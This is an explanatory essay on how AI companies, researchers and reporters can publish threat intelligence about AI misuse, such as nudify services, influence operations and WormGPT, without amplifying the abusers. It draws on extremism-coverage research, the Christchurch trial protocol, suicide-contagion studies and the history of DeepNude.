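# Publishing threat intelligence on AI misuse communities without amplifying them

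## What threat reports disclose and how disclosure can do harm

A threat report is a published account of how particular people misused a system, how investigators found them and what the investigators did about it. The form comes from computer security, where companies have long published reports on hacking groups. AI companies now write such reports about their own users. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2024, and Google and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publish them too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, scams and influence operations (deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them). Anthropic chose cases that were notable and new, and warns that they are not typical, so they do not show how common such misuse is.

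Research groups, newsrooms and regulators publish the same kind of information in other forms. One example is information about a nudify service, a website, app or bot that uses AI to turn a photograph of a real person into a fake nude or sexual image. A university researcher might count the advertisements the service has bought, a reporter might write about it, and a regulator might fine the company behind it and announce the fine.

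Those who publish threat reports want different things from publication. AI companies say they want to help others defend themselves. Google Cloud, for example, says it publishes to improve "our collective understanding of the adversarial misuse of AI". Publishing also earns the companies credit. *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a record of AI companies' disclosures by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, notes Anthropic's regular misuse reports, though it found no information on any Anthropic framework for reporting serious incidents. The consultancy Forrester, in *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem*, praises the companies' openness but calls some of their motives self-serving. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on investigating AI from public sources, recommends reading company disclosures as accounts by an interested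 party, even when the facts are accurate.

That advice seems right for OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), which describes Chinese accounts that attacked OpenAI itself and the data centres its industry needs. Readers can look at the public posts that OpenAI reproduced, but only OpenAI can see the prompts and account records behind much of its public judgement about who is responsible.

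Reporters want readers, and often they also want their coverage to lead to action. According to the Columbia Journalism Review article *After DeepNude, ideas for more conscientious coverage of synthetic media* (2019), the reporter Samantha Cole was confident that her coverage of one nudify app would make platforms act against it. Research groups usually want a platform or a legislature to change something. Regulators want compliance, and a penalty deters others only if they hear about it.

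### What an author can name or withhold

An author who has found misuse faces several decisions, and can be open on one and closed on the next.

- Whether to publish at all. If a company has already banned a set of accounts that nobody followed, a public report may bring them the first real attention they ever had.
- When to publish. Joseph Cox, a reporter at Vice's technology site Motherboard, held back a follow-up about copies of a nudify app until he had confirmed that GitHub, a site for sharing code, had removed them.
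- Whether to name the service. A school, an app store or a payment company can look for a service once it has the name. So can a would-be customer.
- Whether to name the operator, the person or group that runs an abusive service or campaign, as distinct from its users. In OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the company named the self-described institute that the campaign promoted. It did not name a handful of real people in Israel who may have represented the institute, and whose connection to the Russian operators it could not determine.
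- Whether to identify victims. Anthropic mostly describes them by type, as in "a North African government technology authority". Motherboard illustrated its 2019 article with partly censored fake nudes of celebrities, then took them down and apologised when readers objected.
- How much of the method to explain.
- Which technical traces to release.

Naming operators is difficult because the most visible people in a campaign may have been tricked into working for it. One Russian campaign set up a fake research centre and recruited staff in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that OpenAI's evidence suggested these employees did their research in good faith and did not know who they were working for. Publishing a staff list would have exposed them but not the Russian operators.

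An indicator of compromise is a technical trace, such as a domain or file fingerprint, that lets defenders recognise the same attacker. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) ranks these traces by how hard they are for an attacker to change. A file fingerprint changes as soon as the attacker recompiles the program, and switching to a new domain takes slightly more effort. The attacker's tools and working habits are the hardest to change. So the traces that are easiest to share go out of date fastest, while a description of the attacker's tools and habits stays useful to defenders longest but is also what an imitator would most want. Publishing the domain of a server that controls malicious software lets defenders block it, whereas publishing the domain of a nudify service tells potential users where to find it.

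### Between full publication and silence

Private notification means giving names and evidence to platforms, police or other companies without publishing them. Lantern, a programme through which companies exchange leads on child sexual exploitation, works this way. Meta's *Taking Action Against ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2025) reports that the company had passed more than 3,800 web addresses of nudify services to other members since the end of March. According to the *Lantern transparency report 2025* from the Tech Coalition, the industry body that runs Lantern, members shared 5,641 AI-related leads in 2025, up from 327 in 2024. Links to nudify services were the most common kind, and the coalition published none of them. The two counts probably overlap. If they do, the addresses Meta shared in those first few months make up about two thirds of the 2025 total, and the increase would reflect Meta's decision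 to start sharing them more than it reflects any growth in the services. The coalition warns against using its totals to measure prevalence.

Outsiders have little way to judge what private notification achieves. Lantern's members report their enforcement voluntarily, and the coalition publishes combined results for all child exploitation, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the nudify links led to a removal. Recipients also need to know how widely they may share material. Paine and colleagues describe a set of labels for this, from "clear", for information anyone may have, to "red", for information that must stay within the original exchange.

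Redaction hides the parts of a document that could hurt someone and leaves the rest readable. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reproduces a scammer's demand for money and an internal list of targets with details obscured. Aggregate figures leave out individual cases altogether. Anthropic drew one set of findings from 832 accounts it had banned for misuse related to hacking. This lets readers see patterns without learning who the account holders were, but they cannot check any single case.

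Security analysts also "defang" web addresses, which means writing them so that nobody can click them. *Safe and Reversible Sharing of Malicious URLs and Indicators* (Grimminck, 2026) sets out a form in which the made-up domain `bad.example` becomes `bad[.]example`, so software no longer turns the text into a link. An analyst who opens an attacker's page by accident may download malicious software or reveal who is investigating. Grimminck aims to prevent these accidents, not to hide the address. Any reader can put the plain dot back, so defanging does almost nothing to stop a person who wants to use a nudify service.

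An author can also choose strategic silence, a deliberate decision to delay, limit or withhold coverage so as not to spread its subject.

### How publication does harm

Amplification occurs when reporting on an abusive actor increases that actor's audience, customers, skill or standing. This can happen in at least three ways. Coverage can also do harm by making readers overestimate the threat.

Press coverage can bring users to an app. When Motherboard wrote about DeepNude, which Cole had found in 2019, so many people visited the app's homepage that the site temporarily went down. The programmer withdrew the app a day after the article, but CJR noted that some outlets kept reporting new ways to download similar software.

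A detailed threat report can teach attackers the method it describes. Attackers read what defenders publish, and leaked chats from the Conti ransomware gang include discussions of security companies' posts. *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?*, by Flores, Huq and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro, tests how far AI makes this problem worse. The researchers gave an AI coding tool one of the company's published analyses and asked it to recreate the software described there. The result resembled the original to the extent that the post gave details, and it still needed an expert to make it work. The researchers conclude that publication should continue and that its benefits significantly outweigh the risk, but they advise publishers to test how someone might exploit a description before releasing it. The experiment supports this advice better than the conclusion, because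 it measured what an imitator gains but not what defenders gain. Trend Micro also has an interest in continuing to publish.

Exposure can also give an operator status, or proof of success to show the superiors or clients that people who run influence operations often have to satisfy. OpenAI's investigators have repeatedly found such people using ChatGPT to polish reports on their own work. A newspaper article that calls a campaign powerful is useful material for such a report, whether or not the campaign influenced anyone. In *Don't Hype the Disinformation Threat*, a 2024 essay in Foreign Affairs, Thomas Rid, a scholar of covert influence, and his co-authors warned that overblown reports can make Russian operations more successful. They want anyone about to expose an operation to ask whether there is hard evidence to share, whether exposure will revive a dying story, and whether it will damage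 trust in public institutions. On a Tech Policy Press podcast, one of them worried that public discussion was by then "perhaps aiding and abetting the threat actors".

A threat report can damage trust even if the operator gains nothing from it, because readers may come to overestimate the threat. In *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024) randomly assigned 1,790 Americans to read an alarmist article on disinformation, a balanced one or nothing. The alarmist article increased perceived danger and support for heavy restrictions on online speech. The balanced article cited the same alarming studies but added others on the limited reach of false information, and it lowered perceived danger. Participants read only one short article, and the effects were small. Hoes (2026) reports that in survey experiments with 6,127 people in the United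 States, Poland and Hong Kong, fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation reduced belief in both false and true information. Neither study tested a company's threat report, so applying the findings to such reports takes some guesswork.

An author can guard against this by stating how far an operation got. In its June 2026 report, OpenAI placed the Chinese activity in the lowest category of a breakout scale, which measures how far an operation's content spreads beyond the accounts or platform where its operators planted it. PC Gamer relayed this assessment, telling readers that the operation had achieved "basically nothing". But OpenAI also wrote that the targeting of a private company "should raise concerns", and a less careful outlet could have based a headline on that phrase.

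### What publication achieves

Against these risks stand warnings, takedowns, help to law enforcement and public accountability, and not all of them need the same amount of disclosure.

A warning can often work without names. OpenAI describes scams as a sequence in which the scammer makes contact, stirs up a strong emotion and then extracts money. People who recognise that sequence have some protection even against scams that investigators haven't found yet. Names help more when criminals impersonate a specific organisation. For example, the FBI issued a public alert about a fake recovery service whose operators posed as lawyers and the FBI's own complaints centre to steal from people who had already lost money to fraud.

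Takedowns sometimes follow publication within days, as when GitHub and the chat platform Discord moved to ban DeepNude after Motherboard's article. Publication can also help the police by prompting victims to come forward, but the clearest examples of arrests on record here came from private notification. In one Lantern case, in which AI was not central, information from the streaming site Twitch led Meta to a man who appeared to be sexually exploiting boys. British police arrested him, and the Tech Coalition described the case without naming him.

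Public disclosure can hold a platform accountable in a way that private notification cannot, because a platform can ignore a private warning without anyone else knowing. In January 2025 Alexios Mantzarlis, a researcher at Cornell Tech, reported that a single nudify service had run more than 8,000 advertisements on Facebook and Instagram since the previous autumn, according to Engadget's *Meta is cracking down on AI 'nudify' apps*. CBS News also investigated such advertisements, and Meta told the broadcaster that it had removed advertisements, deleted the pages that ran them and blocked the associated websites. In June Meta sued the company behind the service, but an account of the lawsuit in Indicator described nudify advertisements as a continuing presence on Meta's platforms.

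### Why a rise in traffic does not prove amplification

In an invented example, a newspaper names a nudify service, and visits to its website rise from 100,000 in the four weeks before the article to 150,000 in the four weeks after. The article may not have caused all 50,000 extra visits, because the service may have bought advertisements that month, a rival may have closed, or the whole market may have been growing. Comparing the increase with the change in visits to similar services that the newspaper did not name, over the same weeks, gives a better estimate of the article's effect.

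| Service | Visits, four weeks before | Visits, four weeks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named in the article | 100,000 | 150,000 | +50% |
| Unnamed A | 100,000 | 105,000 | +5% |
| Unnamed B | 100,000 | 125,000 | +25% |
| Unnamed C | 100,000 | 160,000 | +60% |

The unnamed services grew by 30% on average. If the named service had grown at the same rate, it would have reached 130,000 visits without the article, so the article would account for the other 20,000. That estimate is uncertain because service C grew faster than the named service without any publicity. With so few services to compare, the article could have had no effect.

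The comparison can also mislead. Reporters tend to notice services that are already taking off, so the figures need to go back far enough to show whether all four were growing at a similar pace before the article. Some readers will search for nudify services in general and land on a rival, which raises traffic to the unnamed services too and makes the article look less harmful than it was. Traffic also includes journalists, police officers and curious readers, few of whom upload a photograph. The crash of DeepNude's homepage is better evidence than most, since the surge came right after the article went live and is unlikely to be a coincidence, but it does not show how many of those visitors wanted the app.

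Claims that disclosure helped need the same test. Meta sued the advertiser five months after Mantzarlis published his count, and said it did so because the advertiser had repeatedly evaded its review process. Before crediting the publicity for the lawsuit, we would want to know whether Meta acted as quickly against nudify advertisers that nobody had written about.

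## What extremism research taught reporters about publicity

Reporters covering mostly white supremacists, conspiracy theorists and mass killers were arguing about amplification before AI companies began publishing threat reports. The rules they worked out are an obvious place to start for anyone writing about AI misuse. Some carry over well, but others would do harm.

### How far-right groups used reporters

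*The Oxygen of Amplification* (Phillips, 2018) examines how the American press covered the far right around the 2016 election. Whitney Phillips, a communications scholar who had studied online trolling for a decade, drew on interviews with 50 people. Most were reporters, editors and freelancers at mainstream or centre-left outlets such as the New York Times, the Guardian and Motherboard, which she focused on because they reach so many people. The rest included journalism professors, ethicists and researchers at news watchdogs.

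In 2016, reporters misread the far right's racist memes in two ways. Some of the younger ones had grown up around 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive jokes. They recognised the style of the memes, assumed the posters were joking and wrote amused round-ups. "I didn't see that this was something fundamentally different," one reporter told Phillips. Reporters without that background took the same posts literally and covered them with alarm. Both kinds of story spread the memes to people who would never have visited 4chan.

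Hillary Clinton's campaign made a similar mistake in September 2016, when it published an explainer about Pepe the Frog, a cartoon that white nationalists had adopted, and reproduced in full a meme that showed the frog beside Donald Trump. Phillips argues that the explainer and the weeks of coverage around it gave a loose collection of groups a mascot, a shared identity and a national audience.

Sometimes the manipulators simply lied. After the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018, 4chan users planted false claims linking the gunman to white supremacists, because they expected reporters to look for such links. The Anti-Defamation League, which tracks hate groups, published the claim after the leader of one such group, who had also fallen for the hoax, confirmed it. News outlets then repeated the story. Joan Donovan, then a researcher at the institute Data & Society, which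 published Phillips's study, calls this technique "source hacking", in which the manipulator deceives an authority and lets the press quote it. Manipulators could use the same trick on AI companies' threat reports, since reporters can rarely check the account records behind them.

Commercial pressure made all this easier. Phillips describes reporters who had traffic quotas and editors who expected them to cover whatever their rivals covered. One reporter who had written extensively about far-right groups said the boom was "really good for me, but really bad for the country".

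Interviews like these record how reporters came to write the stories and what they regretted, but they can't measure how much the coverage helped the far right. On that question, Phillips cites an analysis of election coverage and Twitter links by researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and their partners. They concluded that far-right sites influenced what mainstream outlets covered but had too small an audience to change the national conversation alone.

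### When a story has spread far enough

To decide whether a story should be covered, Phillips first asks whether it has reached a "tipping point", meaning that it has spread beyond the community where it started. She takes the idea from Claire Wardle of First Draft, an organisation that advised newsrooms on false information. If only the regulars of one forum are sharing a meme, an article about it may bring it the attention it lacked. Laura Norkin, a former editor at Refinery29, told Phillips that she turns down a story if it would probably go away without coverage and covering it would do no other good.

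Phillips adds two criteria. One is social benefit, meaning that the story opens a useful conversation or adds to an existing one. The other is harm, both to the people in the story and to anyone readers might hurt with what they learn from it. A cybersecurity writer she interviewed worried, as writers on AI misuse do, that readers might track down someone quoted in an article or repeat the crimes it described.

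For false stories, Phillips passes on a stricter checklist from a science and technology writer. The writer asks whether the falsehood has reached the tipping point, whether readers would learn something worth knowing from a correction, whether they could act on it, and whether correcting the falsehood is worth the risk of entrenching it. The writer drops the story only if every answer is no. Read literally, this rule allows a reporter to cover a hoax that hardly anyone has seen if readers would learn something from the correction.

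These judgements are hard to make consistently. Columbia Journalism Review's *How can journalists stop providing oxygen to trolls and extremists?* (2018) asks whether a mention on one obscure blog would count as a tipping point, or mentions on two. The breakout scale that OpenAI uses for influence operations is an attempt to answer such questions with fixed categories. A clear answer settles whether to publish, but reporters still have to decide what to include. Phillips told Columbia Journalism Review in *Journalists have to walk a fine line* (2019) that a mass shooting passes the tipping point immediately, but that this doesn't oblige reporters to publish everything about it.

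Phillips asks reporters to judge separately whether each personal detail about an extremist, such as a hobby or a family story, is newsworthy. She does not ask them to leave out extremists' names. Her main example of failure is a 2017 New York Times profile of a white nationalist, which described his ordinary daily life and left out what his views meant for the people he might target. Reporters should be much more careful with details about victims, because a home town, an employer or a social media handle can lead harassers to them. Phillips recommends asking victims what they are willing to make public.

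She wants reporters to decide first whether they need to quote the extremist at all. If they do, they should explain the history behind the words and avoid repeating euphemisms. She prefers a description in text to a hateful image. An outlet that has to print the image can put a caption inside it, so that others can't easily reuse it without the context. On links to people's profiles and posts, she warns that an embedded post leads readers to the person who wrote it, who may never have wanted to be in a news story.

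She also asks reporters to say how many people took part in an attack and how they arrived at the count. A headline about "trolls" can make five people look like a movement, and may attract more participants. The advice applies unchanged to threat reports on AI misuse, which can state how many accounts a company banned and how many real people saw their posts.

### Strategic silence and strategic amplification

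Donovan and boyd's *Stop the Presses?* defines strategic silence as the use of editorial discretion for the public good. The two researchers popularised the term, but newsrooms had been practising the idea for about a century. In the 1920s the black press used what it called "dignified silence" to play down the Ku Klux Klan, and Jewish organisations later pressed newspapers to "quarantine" American Nazis.

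Nieman Reports' *When you see me on the news, you’ll know who I am* recounts two episodes that support the approach. In 1921 the New York World investigated the Klan and printed a picture of its secret membership application. According to the historian Felix Harcourt, thousands of readers tore out the form and joined. In the 1960s, Donovan and boyd say, the American Nazi Party recruited more members where local newspapers covered its revival than where Jewish groups had persuaded editors not to. The first is better evidence because readers used the newspaper's own picture to apply. In the second, the party may have drawn coverage in some towns because it was already doing well there.

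Donovan and boyd at first put the burden of proof on the publisher. In a 2018 Guardian article, *The case for quarantining extremist ideas*, they wrote that outlets unable to argue that their reporting serves a just society "must opt for silence". In her talk *Media Manipulation, Strategic Amplification, and Responsible Journalism*, boyd (2018) recalled that people in the news business reacted to this argument with outrage, however much she and Donovan stressed the word "strategic". One newspaper publisher told her that the Pentagon regularly asked him not to print things and that his duty was to inform the public. She agreed, but pointed out that he took great care over those stories, with lawyers and editors checking every line. She wanted newsrooms to take the same care when an extremist was trying to use them.

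Donovan and boyd now prefer the term "strategic amplification". Editors already choose a few stories from thousands, and boyd asks them to consider whom each choice helps and how the wording affects who benefits. The two researchers also apply the idea to platforms, whose algorithms now make many of these choices.

The most relevant part of this argument for AI misuse is about search engines. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's Bing, coined the term "data void" for a search phrase that returns little or no reliable material. According to boyd, manipulators pick or invent such a phrase, publish their own pages and videos that use it, and then try to get journalists to repeat it, even if only to debunk it. Readers who search for the phrase then find the manipulators' material at the top of the results.

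In 2018 a man drove a van into pedestrians in Toronto and killed ten people. Many news reports named the obscure misogynist subculture he belonged to, and Google searches for the name rose 20-fold in a day and stayed above their earlier level. Reporters would not print a phone number for joining the Klan, boyd argued, "so why give them a digital calling card?" The rise in searches shows that coverage made people curious. boyd says the subculture's online world grew afterwards, but she doesn't say how many of the searchers joined it.

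### The rules for the Christchurch trial

In March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. He had written a manifesto, and editors expected him to use his trial to promote it. Senior editors at the country's five main news companies (TVNZ, Stuff, Mediaworks, NZME and RNZ) agreed on a protocol, which the NZ Media Freedom Committee (2019) published. They promised to do the following:

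- limit coverage of statements that actively champion white supremacist or terrorist ideology, including the manifesto, as far as the principles of open justice allow;
- not report any message, image, symbol or hand signal by which the accused or his associates promoted white supremacy;
- pixellate such signals where they could not keep them out of a picture;
- send experienced journalists wherever possible.

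Only the first promise leaves editors any discretion. Neither promise covers the attacker's name. Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern had vowed never to say it, but the editors put it in the title of their statement.

John Gillespie, TVNZ's head of news, said Paul Thompson of RNZ started the discussion among the newsrooms. He told iMediaEthics, for *Christchurch Mosque Shootings*, that the protocol was unprecedented in the country's media history. Under a joint agreement, unlike a private resolution, an editor who holds back a picture doesn't have to worry that a rival will run it. But a joint agreement also invites the suspicion that editors are colluding to keep things from the public. Hal Crawford, the news chief at Mediaworks, addressed this in Newshub's *New Zealand media organisations agree to protocols for covering Christchurch terror attack* (2019), stressing that the guidelines had to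 be consistent with open justice.

The protocol was never tested as intended. The accused pleaded guilty in March 2020, so there was no trial, and he chose not to speak at his sentencing that August.

Newsrooms elsewhere showed restraint without signing an agreement. A study of 6,337 stories about the Christchurch attack, which Nieman Reports describes, found that only 14% of American publications named the gunman and that almost none linked to his manifesto or to the forum where he had posted it. Competing outlets can therefore hold back, even on one of the biggest stories of the year. It is unclear whether this prevented any violence. Six weeks after Christchurch, a gunman who also left a manifesto attacked a synagogue in Poway, California. Phillips told Pacific Standard, in *Does the Media Need to Report on Extremist Manifestos?*, that both documents were connected to the message board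 8chan, where users perform for one another and try to outdo earlier attackers. Those users would have known about Christchurch without newspaper coverage.

### Does coverage cause imitation?

The case for such rules depends on evidence that some people copy what they see in the news. Researchers disagree about whether this happens with mass shootings. Sherry Towers of Arizona State University led a 2015 study that applied a mathematical model of contagion to American records of mass killings and school shootings. The researchers found that the events clustered more than independent events would, given the long-run trend. After a mass killing with firearms, the chance of another was higher for an average of 13 days, and each killing led to at least 0.30 further ones. For school shootings the figure was 0.22.

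Towers and her colleagues had the dates of the attacks but no measure of how much coverage each one received. They suspected that news coverage was the cause because shootings that wounded several people but killed fewer, which usually get only local coverage, did not cluster in the same way. That guess is reasonable, but their data could not test it. The criminologist Adam Lankford and his co-author Sara Tomek re-examined mass killings from 2006 to 2013 and found no short-term contagion, as the clusters looked like what chance would produce. Nieman Reports notes that Lankford's work does not rule out imitators who act much later.

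Other evidence suggests that some killers imitate attacks long after they happen. The man who killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 kept a spreadsheet of earlier killers and their body counts. A model that detects two-week clusters will not detect imitation by someone who studies past attacks for years. Some killers probably do imitate others, but it is much less certain that a particular week's coverage sets off the next attack. Neither study tested whether leaving out a killer's name prevents attacks.

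Research on suicide is stronger. In *Association Between Suicide Reporting in the Media and Suicide* (2020), Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues combined the results of earlier studies. Suicides rose by 13% (margin of error 8% to 18%) in the weeks after news reports of a celebrity's suicide. When the reports gave the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%. Reporting on suicide in general had no clear effect. These studies compare periods before and after a death, so they can't fully separate the effect of the coverage from that of the death itself, which people also hear about from friends and on social media. But grief alone doesn't easily explain the larger rise in deaths by the reported method.

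Austria provides something close to a test of reporting guidelines. In the 1980s, newspapers gave dramatic coverage to a run of suicides on Vienna's subway. In mid-1987, suicide prevention experts gave journalists guidelines asking for shorter, less sensational reports, and the newspapers largely complied. Suicides and attempts on the subway fell by more than 80% between the first and second halves of that year and stayed low. Niederkrotenthaler and Gernot Sonneck later analysed several decades of national figures and estimated that Austria had about 81 fewer suicides a year after the guidelines, with the clearest effect in regions where cooperating newspapers had many readers. This was not a randomised trial, and the subway figures were unusually high just before the change, so some of the fall would probably have happened anyway. The regional pattern makes it less likely that the whole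 effect was a coincidence.

The Austrian newspapers kept reporting on suicide but changed how prominently and in how much detail they covered it. The evidence therefore supports careful coverage more than silence.

### Objections to silence

Erik Wemple, then the Washington Post's media critic, told Nieman Reports that withholding information about a killer or an untrue statement by a national figure conflicts with the public's right to know. The filmmaker Errol Morris asked who would have the authority to decide. Newsrooms already make such decisions, though not always consistently. Several have kept quiet about kidnapped journalists to protect them. Tom Teves, whose son died in the 2012 shooting at a cinema in Aurora, Colorado, asks why they won't show other people's children the same consideration. His group, No Notoriety, wants outlets to play down killers' names and pictures.

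A more practical objection is that people get no warning if reporters stay silent. Advocates of restraint have mostly accepted this. No Notoriety makes an exception for a suspect who is still at large, and wants outlets to report facts about a killer's background and motives. Kyle Clark, a television anchor in Denver, uses a suspect's name and face early on, when viewers may recognise the person and come forward with information, then drops the name as the investigation goes on. Phillips also wants reporters to spend more time on the people a group threatens. Those people need to know what the group does and how to recognise it, and reporters can often explain this without repeating its slogans.

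Phillips warns that silence may also let a movement grow unnoticed, and that a less knowledgeable reporter may cover the story badly. Reporters can reduce the first risk by following a group for months and holding the story until there is a reason to run it, since strategic silence limits only what they publish. But this works only while a group is small, because editors can't contain views that candidates for office already hold. PEN America's *Hate in the Headlines*, which draws on 75 interviews with journalists and other experts, argues that extremist ideas have moved into mainstream American politics. It cites a count in which at least 201 of 552 Republican candidates in the 2022 midterms denied the result of the 2020 presidential election.

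Close coverage can also hurt extremists. In 2017 Vice News Tonight filmed white nationalists at a rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, and showed that many had come for violence. The programme probably made one of the men it featured better known, but he later pleaded guilty to assault. He also lost his Facebook and Instagram profiles over statements he had made about the rally, and said two payment companies had closed his accounts.

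The hardest objection to answer is that newsrooms no longer control what spreads. boyd tells of a Florida pastor with a congregation of about fifty who threatened in 2010 to burn the Quran. Large news organisations mostly ignored him at first, but coverage by bloggers and smaller outlets put pressure on them until he was a worldwide story. He dropped the plan, attention faded, and in March 2011 he oversaw a burning. At least 12 people died in the protests that followed in Afghanistan. For boyd, this shows that a large outlet's decision still matters, since the story grew far bigger once the major organisations joined in. But it also shows that coverage elsewhere can pressure them into reporting a story they had ignored. Restraint by large outlets can slow a story's spread and reduce its audience, but it works much better if platforms and smaller publishers cooperate.

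### Where the comparison with AI misuse fails

These rules are meant for reporting on people who want attention. Some people who misuse AI want it too, but others want customers or secrecy, and the same rule affects them differently.

The rules fit influence operations best. Propagandists want people to see and repeat their material, so it makes sense to check whether a campaign has spread beyond its own accounts before writing about it, and to avoid reprinting its slogans and images. But while a white nationalist usually wants recruits, an influence operator who has to show results to a client can benefit from an article even if no potential recruit reads it.

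Nudify sellers want customers, and boyd's point about search terms applies to them even more directly than to hate groups, because a search for a service's name is likely to bring up the service itself. Readers can also act on the name far more quickly. Someone who looks up a nudify service can upload a classmate's photograph within minutes, whereas someone who looks up an ideology has to read about it, come to believe it and decide to act before anyone else gets hurt, and most people never get that far. As a hypothetical example, if 100,000 people read an article that named a service and one in a thousand tried it on a real person, there would be about 100 victims.

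The tipping point is a poor guide here. A service might have a million users and still be unknown to most readers of a national newspaper, so a reporter who decides it has already spread widely could introduce it to a new market. It would be more useful to ask what a potential customer could learn from the article but not from a simple search. Often they could learn which service works. For example, a reporter who tests a tool and writes that the results look real has given it a good review, even if the rest of the article is critical.

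The best time to publish a name can also differ. Clark names a suspect early and stops later, because the name is most useful while the suspect is free. Naming a nudify service may be most dangerous on the first day, when the site is still running and app stores and payment companies have not yet acted. If a reporter tells those companies privately and waits for them to respond before publishing, readers who look up the name may find nothing to use. DeepNude was still on sale when the article appeared, and a crowd of visitors knocked its homepage offline.

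Losing revenue also hurts sellers more than ideologues. When Apple, Facebook, Spotify and YouTube removed a well-known conspiracy theorist's channels in 2018, the news coverage sent thousands of people to his app and website, according to boyd. The bans cost him significant revenue, but she argues that money was not his priority. Money is a nudify seller's priority, so a seller who gains curious visitors but can't take their payments is worse off. Publicity may therefore damage the business if it gets payment companies and advertisers to act quickly, but help it if they are slow.

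The studies of killers also offer little evidence about who would imitate a seller. Many of the killers wanted fame, which is why campaigners focus on names and faces. Someone thinking of starting a nudify service is more likely to be interested in what existing services earn. An estimate of their income can help persuade a regulator that the problem is serious, but competitors also learn from it that there is money to be made.

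Silence can do the most damage when the subject is an intruder, someone who uses AI to break into computer networks. A spy or thief inside a network wants to go unnoticed, so silence protects them and leaves their next targets exposed, while publishing the addresses of their servers forces them to rebuild. Extortion gangs are a partial exception, because a fearsome reputation may persuade victims to pay. The suicide research still suggests one reason for care, since the effect was largest where reports described a method. That research concerns people in crisis, and its percentages can't predict what a hacker will do with a technical report. But it is a reason to decide separately whether to report an intrusion and whether to explain how the intruder did it.

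Phillips's advice on victims applies almost unchanged to nudify services, and it may matter even more there. If an article identifies someone whose face appears in a fake nude, some readers will search for the picture.

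## DeepNude and WormGPT, two tools that news coverage made famous

Few people would have heard of DeepNude or WormGPT without the press. DeepNude, a program on sale in June 2019, turned photographs of women into fake nudes. WormGPT was a chatbot that its makers sold to criminals in the summer of 2023. Both closed within weeks of their first coverage, and both had imitators. The dates only partly support the idea that press coverage caused the closures and inspired the imitators.

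### How DeepNude spread

Samantha Cole's *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman*, published on Vice's Motherboard on 26 June 2019, dates DeepNude's release to 23 June. Synced's *DeepFake Nudie App Goes Viral, Then Shuts Down* (2019) gives March. According to TechSpot's *Deepfake app that turned photos of women into nudes* (2019), the program got little attention before Cole's story.

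Cole named the program and showed part of its website, but let the anonymous developer use an alias. She tested the program on dozens of photographs, and her findings were useful to anyone deciding whether to spend $50 on it. She reported that the best results were passably realistic, described the kinds of photograph that produced them, and noted that a buyer could easily remove the stamp marking an image as fake. She also quoted lawyers and a campaigner on the harm to women.

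The crowd that crashed the website included people trying to download the software, according to the BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down*. The developer took the app offline on 27 June. Cole (2019), in *Creator of DeepNude, App That Undresses Photos of Women, Takes It Offline*, reported that he said he had expected a few sales a month, had lost control of the traffic and did not want to make money this way. He offered refunds and asked owners not to share their copies. The BBC pointed out that those copies still worked, and the developer predicted that some would circulate. AFP's *'DeepNude' app to 'undress' women shut down after furor* (2019) quotes the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a campaign group, warning that people would use the app even though its creator had withdrawn it.

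On the afternoon of 27 June Motherboard also took down its fake nudes of celebrities and apologised. In The Wire's *Fake Nudes Could Become a Big Problem*, an essay first published by Slate, Shannon Palus accepted that the pictures showed what the app could do, but thought Cole's written description had already done so without victimising anyone. An academic website that reposted Cole's article in early July noted that people could still easily find the pictures by searching for the app's name.

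GitHub and Discord banned copies of the program, but in mid-July Poynter (2019) reported that the code was still available on a popular code-hosting site. *The Scariest Thing About DeepNude Wasn’t the Software* (Alptraum, 2019) reported that copies had resurfaced on GitHub itself. By then a Singapore newspaper had reported that a 27-year-old woman had found an ordinary photograph of herself on a sex forum, altered to make her look naked.

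A year later the software was reaching people who could not have installed it themselves. The Verge's *Deepfake bots on Telegram* reports that Sensity, a security company that tracks deepfakes, found bots on the messaging app Telegram that returned a fake nude when a user sent them a photograph. The bots ran on DeepNude's software, which other programmers had reverse-engineered and improved. By July 2020 users had shared more than 100,000 of the images in public channels, and the total was higher because users kept other images to themselves. In a poll in one of the main channels, most users said they wanted pictures of women they knew. A limited number of the images showed people who appeared to be under age.

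The Verge named DeepNude, which had long since been withdrawn from sale, but did not name the bots or their channels. Its reporters and Sensity asked Telegram why it allowed the bots, and neither had received a reply when the article appeared. Many of the channels were still active at that point.

### The argument over Motherboard's article

According to CJR, some readers, including the software engineer Kelly Ellis, suggested that Cole had made an obscure, harmful app go viral. Cole replied that reporters constantly decide which subjects are newsworthy, which are seeking attention and which are too small to cover, and she called this "our core job as journalists". She had grounds to expect results, because her reporting on deepfakes in 2017 had helped push Twitter and Reddit to act against non-consensual pornography. Karen Hao, then at MIT Technology Review, thought that stories about DeepNude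 might help change the law.

Cole's reply explains who should make the decision but not why DeepNude was big enough to cover. It had been on sale for three days and would probably have failed Phillips's tipping-point test. The better defence of the coverage is that anyone with $50 could already buy the software, and its victims had no other way to learn that it existed.

The authors of the CJR article, Dan Bateyko and Muira McCammon, proposed several changes to this kind of coverage. They wanted reporters to:

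- illustrate such stories without samples of the product, as Vox and the Washington Post had done with DeepNude;
- put the effect on victims ahead of the programmer's account of himself;
- delay a story where necessary and link sparingly;
- put a permanent watermark on any altered image they do print.

Kendra Albert, who taught at Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic, was more worried about links to GitHub than about links to deepfake websites, because GitHub lets anyone copy code. Joseph Cox waited until GitHub had removed copies of DeepNude before he published a follow-up, which addresses that worry.

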